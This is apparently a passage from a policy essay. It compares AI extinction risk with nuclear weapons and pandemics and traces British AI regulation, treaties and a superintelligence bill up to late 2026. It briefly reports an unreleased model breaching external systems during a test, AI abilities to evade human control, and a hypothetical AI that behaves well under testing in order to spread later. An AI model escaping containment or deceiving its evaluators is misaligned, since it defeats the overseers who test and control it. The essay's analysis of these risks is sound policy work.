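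AI developers have no explanation of that kind. The closest they offer is a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described an early attempt in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The team listed nine ways a model with unintended aims could do harm, and defended a few dozen small claims about how the model behaved and what monitoring would catch. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), and concedes that each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

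The 1942 argument covered any bomb the project could build, but a safety case is evidence about only one AI model, so each new model needs its own. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) adds that the gamble with superintelligence would recur, so the chance of keeping control would shrink exponentially. If each gamble carried a 1% risk of losing control, the chance of keeping it through a hundred gambles would be about 37%.

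The wartime physicists were also a flawed example. Ord points out that secrecy ruled out any external review, and that the people checking the calculation wanted the bomb. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield five megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Ord suggests that a separate team should have repeated the ignition analysis and another should have argued against going ahead. Kent proposes that society agree on an acceptable risk in advance and bring in experts with no stake in the experiment. AI companies could do both now, without waiting for a theory of superintelligence.

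Browne is right that the calculation is missing, but we can't infer the size of the danger from the lack of a safety proof. Teller had described a definite mechanism that other physicists could test against known physics, whereas nobody has specified loss of control precisely enough for it to be tested that way. This is a good reason for caution and for giving the problem priority, as the Statement asks, but it doesn't support a figure like 90%.

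### Dangerous pathogens and laboratory leaks

For fifty years, biologists have argued about research that could kill the people it is meant to help. In the 1970s they briefly suspended some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compares that moratorium with calls for a pause on AI. In 2005 scientists published a study reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. A few years later, a dispute arose over gain-of-function research on H5N1 bird flu, in which experiments give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

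Oversight of this research seems to have some of the same weaknesses as oversight of AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) criticises American biosafety policy for covering only institutions that take grants from the National Institutes of Health, even though private laboratories also do significant work. Some of the rules require scientists to judge whether they can reasonably anticipate that an experiment will produce a more infectious pathogen. A company about to train a larger AI model faces much the same question about the model's abilities, probably with less evidence.

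AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons and pandemics in its risk of accidents. Ashish Jha, who coordinated the White House response to COVID-19, said in Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) that he worried most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons programme. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model got into external systems during an internal cybersecurity test in the summer of 2026. OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of that type while it strengthened its safeguards. As in a laboratory leak, containment failed during research. But unlike an escaped virus, which needs only hosts, a frontier model still needs a great deal of computing hardware, which its owner can usually switch off.

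Some writers take the parallel further than the evidence supports. *On AI, let's not replicate the gain-of-function failures*, a 2026 opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, treats gain-of-function research as the cause of the last pandemic. Scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from, so an argument about AI that relies on a laboratory origin is open to the same dispute.

Outbreak response offers a clearer lesson, which is that delay is dangerous. If infections double every three days, a government that waits two weeks faces about 25 times as many. A released model may spread even faster, since thousands of people can download it on the first day and nobody can recall the copies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes how TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, adopted for AI the four phases that Chinese law prescribes for emergencies,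 including disease outbreaks: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Early warning will be the hardest phase to copy, because there may be no equivalent of sick patients to alert anyone to a misbehaving AI system.

AI differs from a pandemic in that it could pursue goals. A virus can evolve past a vaccine, but it cannot behave well during a test in order to spread later, or seek out the people it missed. A superintelligence with aims hostile to human life might do both. Browne's RUSI article makes the same distinction for nuclear weapons, calling a nuclear weapon "an instrument rather than an agent". This difference may partly explain why the XPT's superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe more likely to end in extinction than a nuclear or biological one. Pandemics and nuclear weapons therefore offer little guidance on the pursuit of goals, the feature that makes people fear extinction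 from AI.

### When one danger causes another

AI could also bring about a pandemic or a nuclear war, so the three risks overlap. Someone can accept this without believing in superintelligence. In his Nobel banquet speech, quoted by Physics World, Hinton warned that people might use AI to create "terrible new viruses".

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) divides a biological attack into successive stages. Someone with bad intentions forms an idea, turns it into biological data such as a genome, makes a live organism from the data, cultures and tests it, and releases it. AI helps most obviously with the information. The International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that general-purpose systems can give detailed laboratory instructions and help with troubleshooting, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). The later stages have depended on hands-on skill learned in professional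 laboratories, and *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) identifies this as one of the main historical safeguards. AI connected to automated laboratories may weaken that safeguard.

The harm could also be accidental. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* warns that AI may draw hobbyists and poorly equipped laboratories, most of them well-meaning, into work with dangerous materials.

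The overlap between AI and nuclear risk has received less attention in this literature, and Hatz's selection rules excluded some of the work on AI in military decisions. Matheny gave missile warning as an example of a use of AI that needs careful risk assessment beforehand. A system that misclassified a harmless signal as an attack could push leaders towards a launch with only minutes to think. A better system might also catch errors that people miss, so AI could raise or lower the overall risk. Rivalry over AI could also lead to war, even with no AI in the chain of command. If nuclear-armed states deterred one another by threatening each other's data centres, as Hendrycks and his co-authors propose, a single attack on a data centre could escalate.

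A ranking therefore depends on how forecasters attribute risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, for example, estimates that AI could raise the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. If forecasters classify deaths by what kills people, the whole 1.5% counts as pandemic risk. If they attribute to AI every case in which somebody used it, nearly all of the 1.5% could count as AI risk, including attacks that would have succeeded anyway. If they attribute to AI only the risk it adds, 1.2 percentage points count as AI risk and the remaining 0.3 as pandemic risk.

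Counting the difference is the fairest way to judge how dangerous AI is, because it measures the risk that would disappear if AI gave no help. A forecaster who enters the full 1.5% under both AI and pandemics can still compare the two, but adding them would count the same risk twice. Even the fair split can mislead a government deciding what to fund, because better vaccines would reduce the danger from all of these epidemics, however they started, while safeguards on AI models could remove at most the 1.2 points. Much of the cheapest protection against AI may therefore come from spending on pandemics. Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after estimate for AI in nuclear command, so the nuclear share of AI's risk remains a guess. It could be negative if AI-assisted warning systems prevent more false alarms than they cause.

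## What did the comparison ask of governments, and what did Britain do?

The Statement called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but left governments to decide what that meant. Governments had spent decades working out what to do about nuclear weapons and pandemics, mostly through treaties. Their record suggests what a similar effort on AI could involve and how much of it rival states would accept.

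### What states have promised on the two older dangers

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed within a year. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from mining onward. The authority would have wide rights of inspection, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up the veto. It abstained when the commission approved the proposal that December, which in effect killed the plan. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

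The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, required much less of the superpowers. It lets the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, provided they don't help others get them and they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire any, and in return gets access to civilian nuclear technology. These members must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors count it, seal it and monitor it with cameras. The IAEA cannot punish states, but it can report them to the UN Security Council.

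This has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and today nine do. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, North Korea left and built weapons, and Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors in the 1980s. The promise to disarm has been the least well kept. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mainly because Washington and Moscow cut their arsenals. The last treaty limiting those arsenals expired in February 2026.

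Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to forgo a weapon the United States already had, and to trust the Americans to disarm later. The 1970 treaty let both superpowers keep their weapons, and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Inspectors could also check compliance by counting nuclear material. Rivals seem to accept limits that protect a position they already hold, if they can catch each other cheating. AI doesn't clearly meet either condition. The United States and China are still competing for the lead, and whichever thought itself behind would probably see a freeze much as Stalin saw Baruch's plan. Inspectors could count chips, but they would find it much harder to check what a rival runs on them.

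Campaigners for an AI treaty tend to cite successful treaties as precedents. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures asked for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). The trade site CoinGeek reported that the campaign's website cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention as evidence that such cooperation is achievable. The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward choice, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme after joining it. Transformer's *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* instead cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified. This is a stronger precedent, since it bans a whole class of weapon and has inspectors. But by the 1990s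 most armies thought chemical weapons were not worth keeping, and no major power thinks that about AI.

A narrower treaty, covering only AI in nuclear weapons operations, might be easier to agree on because every nuclear-armed state has reason to fear a launch by mistake, whether its own or a rival's. In July 2026, a group of Nobel laureates and other experts called for a ban on the "reckless integration" of AI in these operations (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*).

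On pandemics, states have accepted a duty to warn each other but very little inspection. Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO cannot fine a government for staying silent or send in investigators without that government's consent. At the end of 2019, it learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a notice on the city health commission's website and a disease-monitoring mailing list, before China had formally told it anything. Countries that report honestly can also face travel restrictions. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, Britain suspended flights from the region within two days.

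In May 2025, five years after a pandemic that had killed millions, the WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The talks had taken more than three years. The agreement commits states to plan for prevention and surveillance. Drug companies that take part would give the WHO rapid access to 20% of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The agreement denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Negotiators left the hardest issue, the terms for sharing pathogen samples, to an annex that states had to agree on before any of them could sign the agreement. It also needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so it was not binding on any state when it was adopted.

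### Sunak's alternative

Sunak copied neither approach. In his October 2023 speech he said Britain would not rush to regulate, because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce on frontier AI, which he now turned into the AI Safety Institute (AISI). At Bletchley, several leading companies agreed to let governments test their AI models before release, but the agreement was not legally binding. Sunak also proposed an expert panel on the science, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the Statement had not mentioned climate change.

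The panel, which Bengio chairs, has delivered what he asked for. The 30 countries at Bletchley commissioned its first full report, published in January 2025, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a debate in January 2026. The AI Policy Podcast's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026) says that a second came out on 3 February 2026, with contributions from over 100 experts. The panel also issues shorter updates between editions. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) update from November describes better techniques for training and monitoring models, but finds that it is often uncertain how well they prevent harm. The reports do not recommend policies. The climate precedent is not very encouraging either, since global emissions kept rising for decades after the climate panel's first report in 1990.

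There is a good case for understanding AI before regulating it. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* admitted in 2023 that the abilities of existing models "may be greater than we have been able to assess". Officials who cannot measure an ability will struggle to write a rule about it, and a bad rule might drive developers away or stop them sharing what they know. Testing also gives ministers evidence that doesn't come from the companies. For example, AISI found in December 2025 that some abilities a model would need to evade human control were improving. Ministers have continued to make this argument. Lloyd (2026), in *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, quotes the government promising to keep policy "grounded in the evidence".

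Critics reply that governments do not treat the older dangers this way, and would not let a private company enrich uranium while the state was still learning about it. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes the Statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and concludes that governments should prohibit developing superintelligence for the foreseeable future. In a Lords debate in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), one peer recalled the Warnock committee on fertility treatment. In 1984, long before scientists could keep a human embryo alive for 14 days, the committee proposed banning experiments on embryos beyond that age.

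The Warnock example shows that a country can legislate ahead of the science, but its 14-day limit is easy to measure, and superintelligence has no comparable line. Campaigners who want a ban have to say exactly what a laboratory must not do, which is difficult for the same reason that Sunak gave for waiting.

### The law that Labour promised

Labour won the 2024 election with a promise of binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The Lords Library briefing traces how the plan shrank. The King's Speech repeated the promise that July, and in January 2025 the government said it intended to put AISI on a statutory footing. In March a minister said the government was still refining its proposals. By June, according to press reports, the government had replaced its plan for a short AI bill with one for a larger bill in a later session. In December the technology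 secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was thinking about specific areas "rather than a big all-encompassing bill". When the Lords debated the subject in January 2026, Britain still had no law specifically on AI.

Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. The text was mainly about inclusivity and sustainability, and British officials complained that it did too little on national security, so the refusal may not have been part of the same retreat. Three days later the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, to reflect what it called a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The institute would no longer work on bias. These changes moved it closer to the dangers in the Statement and further from the civil society groups who had protested before Bletchley.

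Officials also became more willing to talk about loss of control. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, listed AI systems that might evade human control among potential future threats, while warning against hype. In a written answer that December, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. But the department publicly told campaigners that "AI is already regulated in the UK", as quoted in CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

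In May 2026 an MP asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were enough for risks "on a par with nuclear or biological threats". He began with the rules that apply when someone uses an AI system, then mentioned new powers over illegal content from chatbots, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). These measures cover how people use AI but say little about how companies build it, and neither would stop a company from training a dangerous model.

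### A superintelligence bill and a call for a treaty

By the summer of 2026 the pressure was coming from inside Parliament. Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that more than 125 lawmakers backed a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as such a threat. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence, organised the campaign. Its *Campaign Statement* invokes the 2023 Statement but leaves out pandemics and nuclear war, and it asks for the binding regulation that Labour had promised. The campaign's supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Des Browne. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer leading the campaign, told Ahmed that Britain was "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models". If she is right, Britain is in much the same position as a state without nuclear weapons, and needs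 a treaty partly because it can't control the leading developers itself.

On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI system that can seriously damage British security by neutralising or getting around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The draft would make it a crime to develop such a system deliberately or recklessly, punishable by up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Ministers would designate suppliers of computing power, which would have to keep records of who uses it, how much and for what, similar to the accounts of nuclear material that the IAEA checks. Ministers would also have to seek a global ban.

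The draft's boldest clause bans automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing other AI systems without a person approving each main stage. The ban applies, with the same penalties, whether or not the people responsible want superintelligence. This partly solves the Warnock problem, because a court could examine how a laboratory works today instead of guessing what its next model might become. The clause also makes the bill far more disruptive, because AI companies already use AI in this way. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would have to change its work or move it abroad, while American and Chinese rivals could carry on until a treaty stopped them.

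The bill has almost no chance of becoming law. Bills from individual MPs rarely get the parliamentary time or government support they need, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The government said a ban was not the "right approach", but it was exploring narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The writer Timandra Harkness argued in UnHerd (2026) that trying to stop the technology was futile and that the authorities should protect infrastructure, noting that a fire at one substation had closed Heathrow. Her advice is sensible whatever one thinks of superintelligence, but a sturdier electricity grid would not help people regain control of an AI system.

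The day after Sobel introduced the bill, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic gave the campaign a much larger audience. Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called for a multinational treaty on the "safe and regulated development of superintelligence". He wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, and to the heads of the UN and the OECD. Jones did not want a ban, so his proposal was closer to the Non-Proliferation Treaty than to Sobel's bill.

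City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* covered this and a failure of voluntary testing. AISI had received no access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Anthropic had made a version with fewer safeguards available only to a small number of vetted American organisations. The week before, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release, so voluntary testing does work when a company cooperates. Anthropic broke no legal obligation by not giving AISI access, whereas a country that has signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty does break one if it obstructs inspectors.

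### Burnham's line in the sand

Burnham had given Narayan a seat at the cabinet table, but Narayan was still trying to calm the debate. In September he said that countries should "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*, 2026). In October he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and called for a middle ground between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*, 2026).

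Later that month, Narayan (2026) promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* to legislate "wherever necessary", but argued that expert institutions mattered as much as laws. His example was the factory inspectorate, set up in 1833 with four inspectors after earlier laws against child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The example counts against his argument, though, because those inspectors had a legal right to enter factories, whereas AISI's hundred or more technical experts need an invitation.

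AISI then supplied a strong argument against waiting. On 29 November its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They said they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way" (quoted in Self, 2026, *Burnham*). After three years of testing, this was a firmer warning than government scientists had given in 2023, when they said only that they could not rule out an existential threat. It also gave reason to doubt that more testing would settle the matter in time.

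Burnham published the letter on 30 November and told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails on which he wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
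- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

Burnham plans to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of major economies in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The recent Budget added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but that money has to cover cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier AI testing. Like Sunak, he consulted Amodei and Hassabis, and he planned to speak to Altman. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he said he did not want to be alarmist, but admitted that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

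The official account of Burnham's plan does not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. But two days later, Narayan suggested he was worried that AI could lead to human extinction (Lynch, 2026, *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*).

The third guardrail could become something like IAEA inspection if the G20 made it compulsory. For now, Burnham has asked the companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with testing. As the table shows, little of British policy is compulsory.

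| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| AISI testing before release | Under way since 2023 | Nobody; a company can decline |
| International AI Safety Report | Two full editions | Nobody |
| Chatbot powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Law | Chatbot providers, if ministers use the powers |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Government plans to pass it | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, once passed |
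| Superintelligence bill | Introduced without government support | Nobody yet; AI developers and computing suppliers if passed |
| Four guardrails and Manchester Compact | Proposal for the G20 | Nobody |

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is the most substantial binding measure. It sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting serious attacks, the same deadline the WHO sets for outbreaks, but it mostly regulates the organisations an AI-assisted attack might hit. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an attempt by Sobel and more than ten other MPs to add a last-resort power for a minister to order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. The amendment Burnham announced commits the government to reviewing whether the bill's rules should cover its own services.
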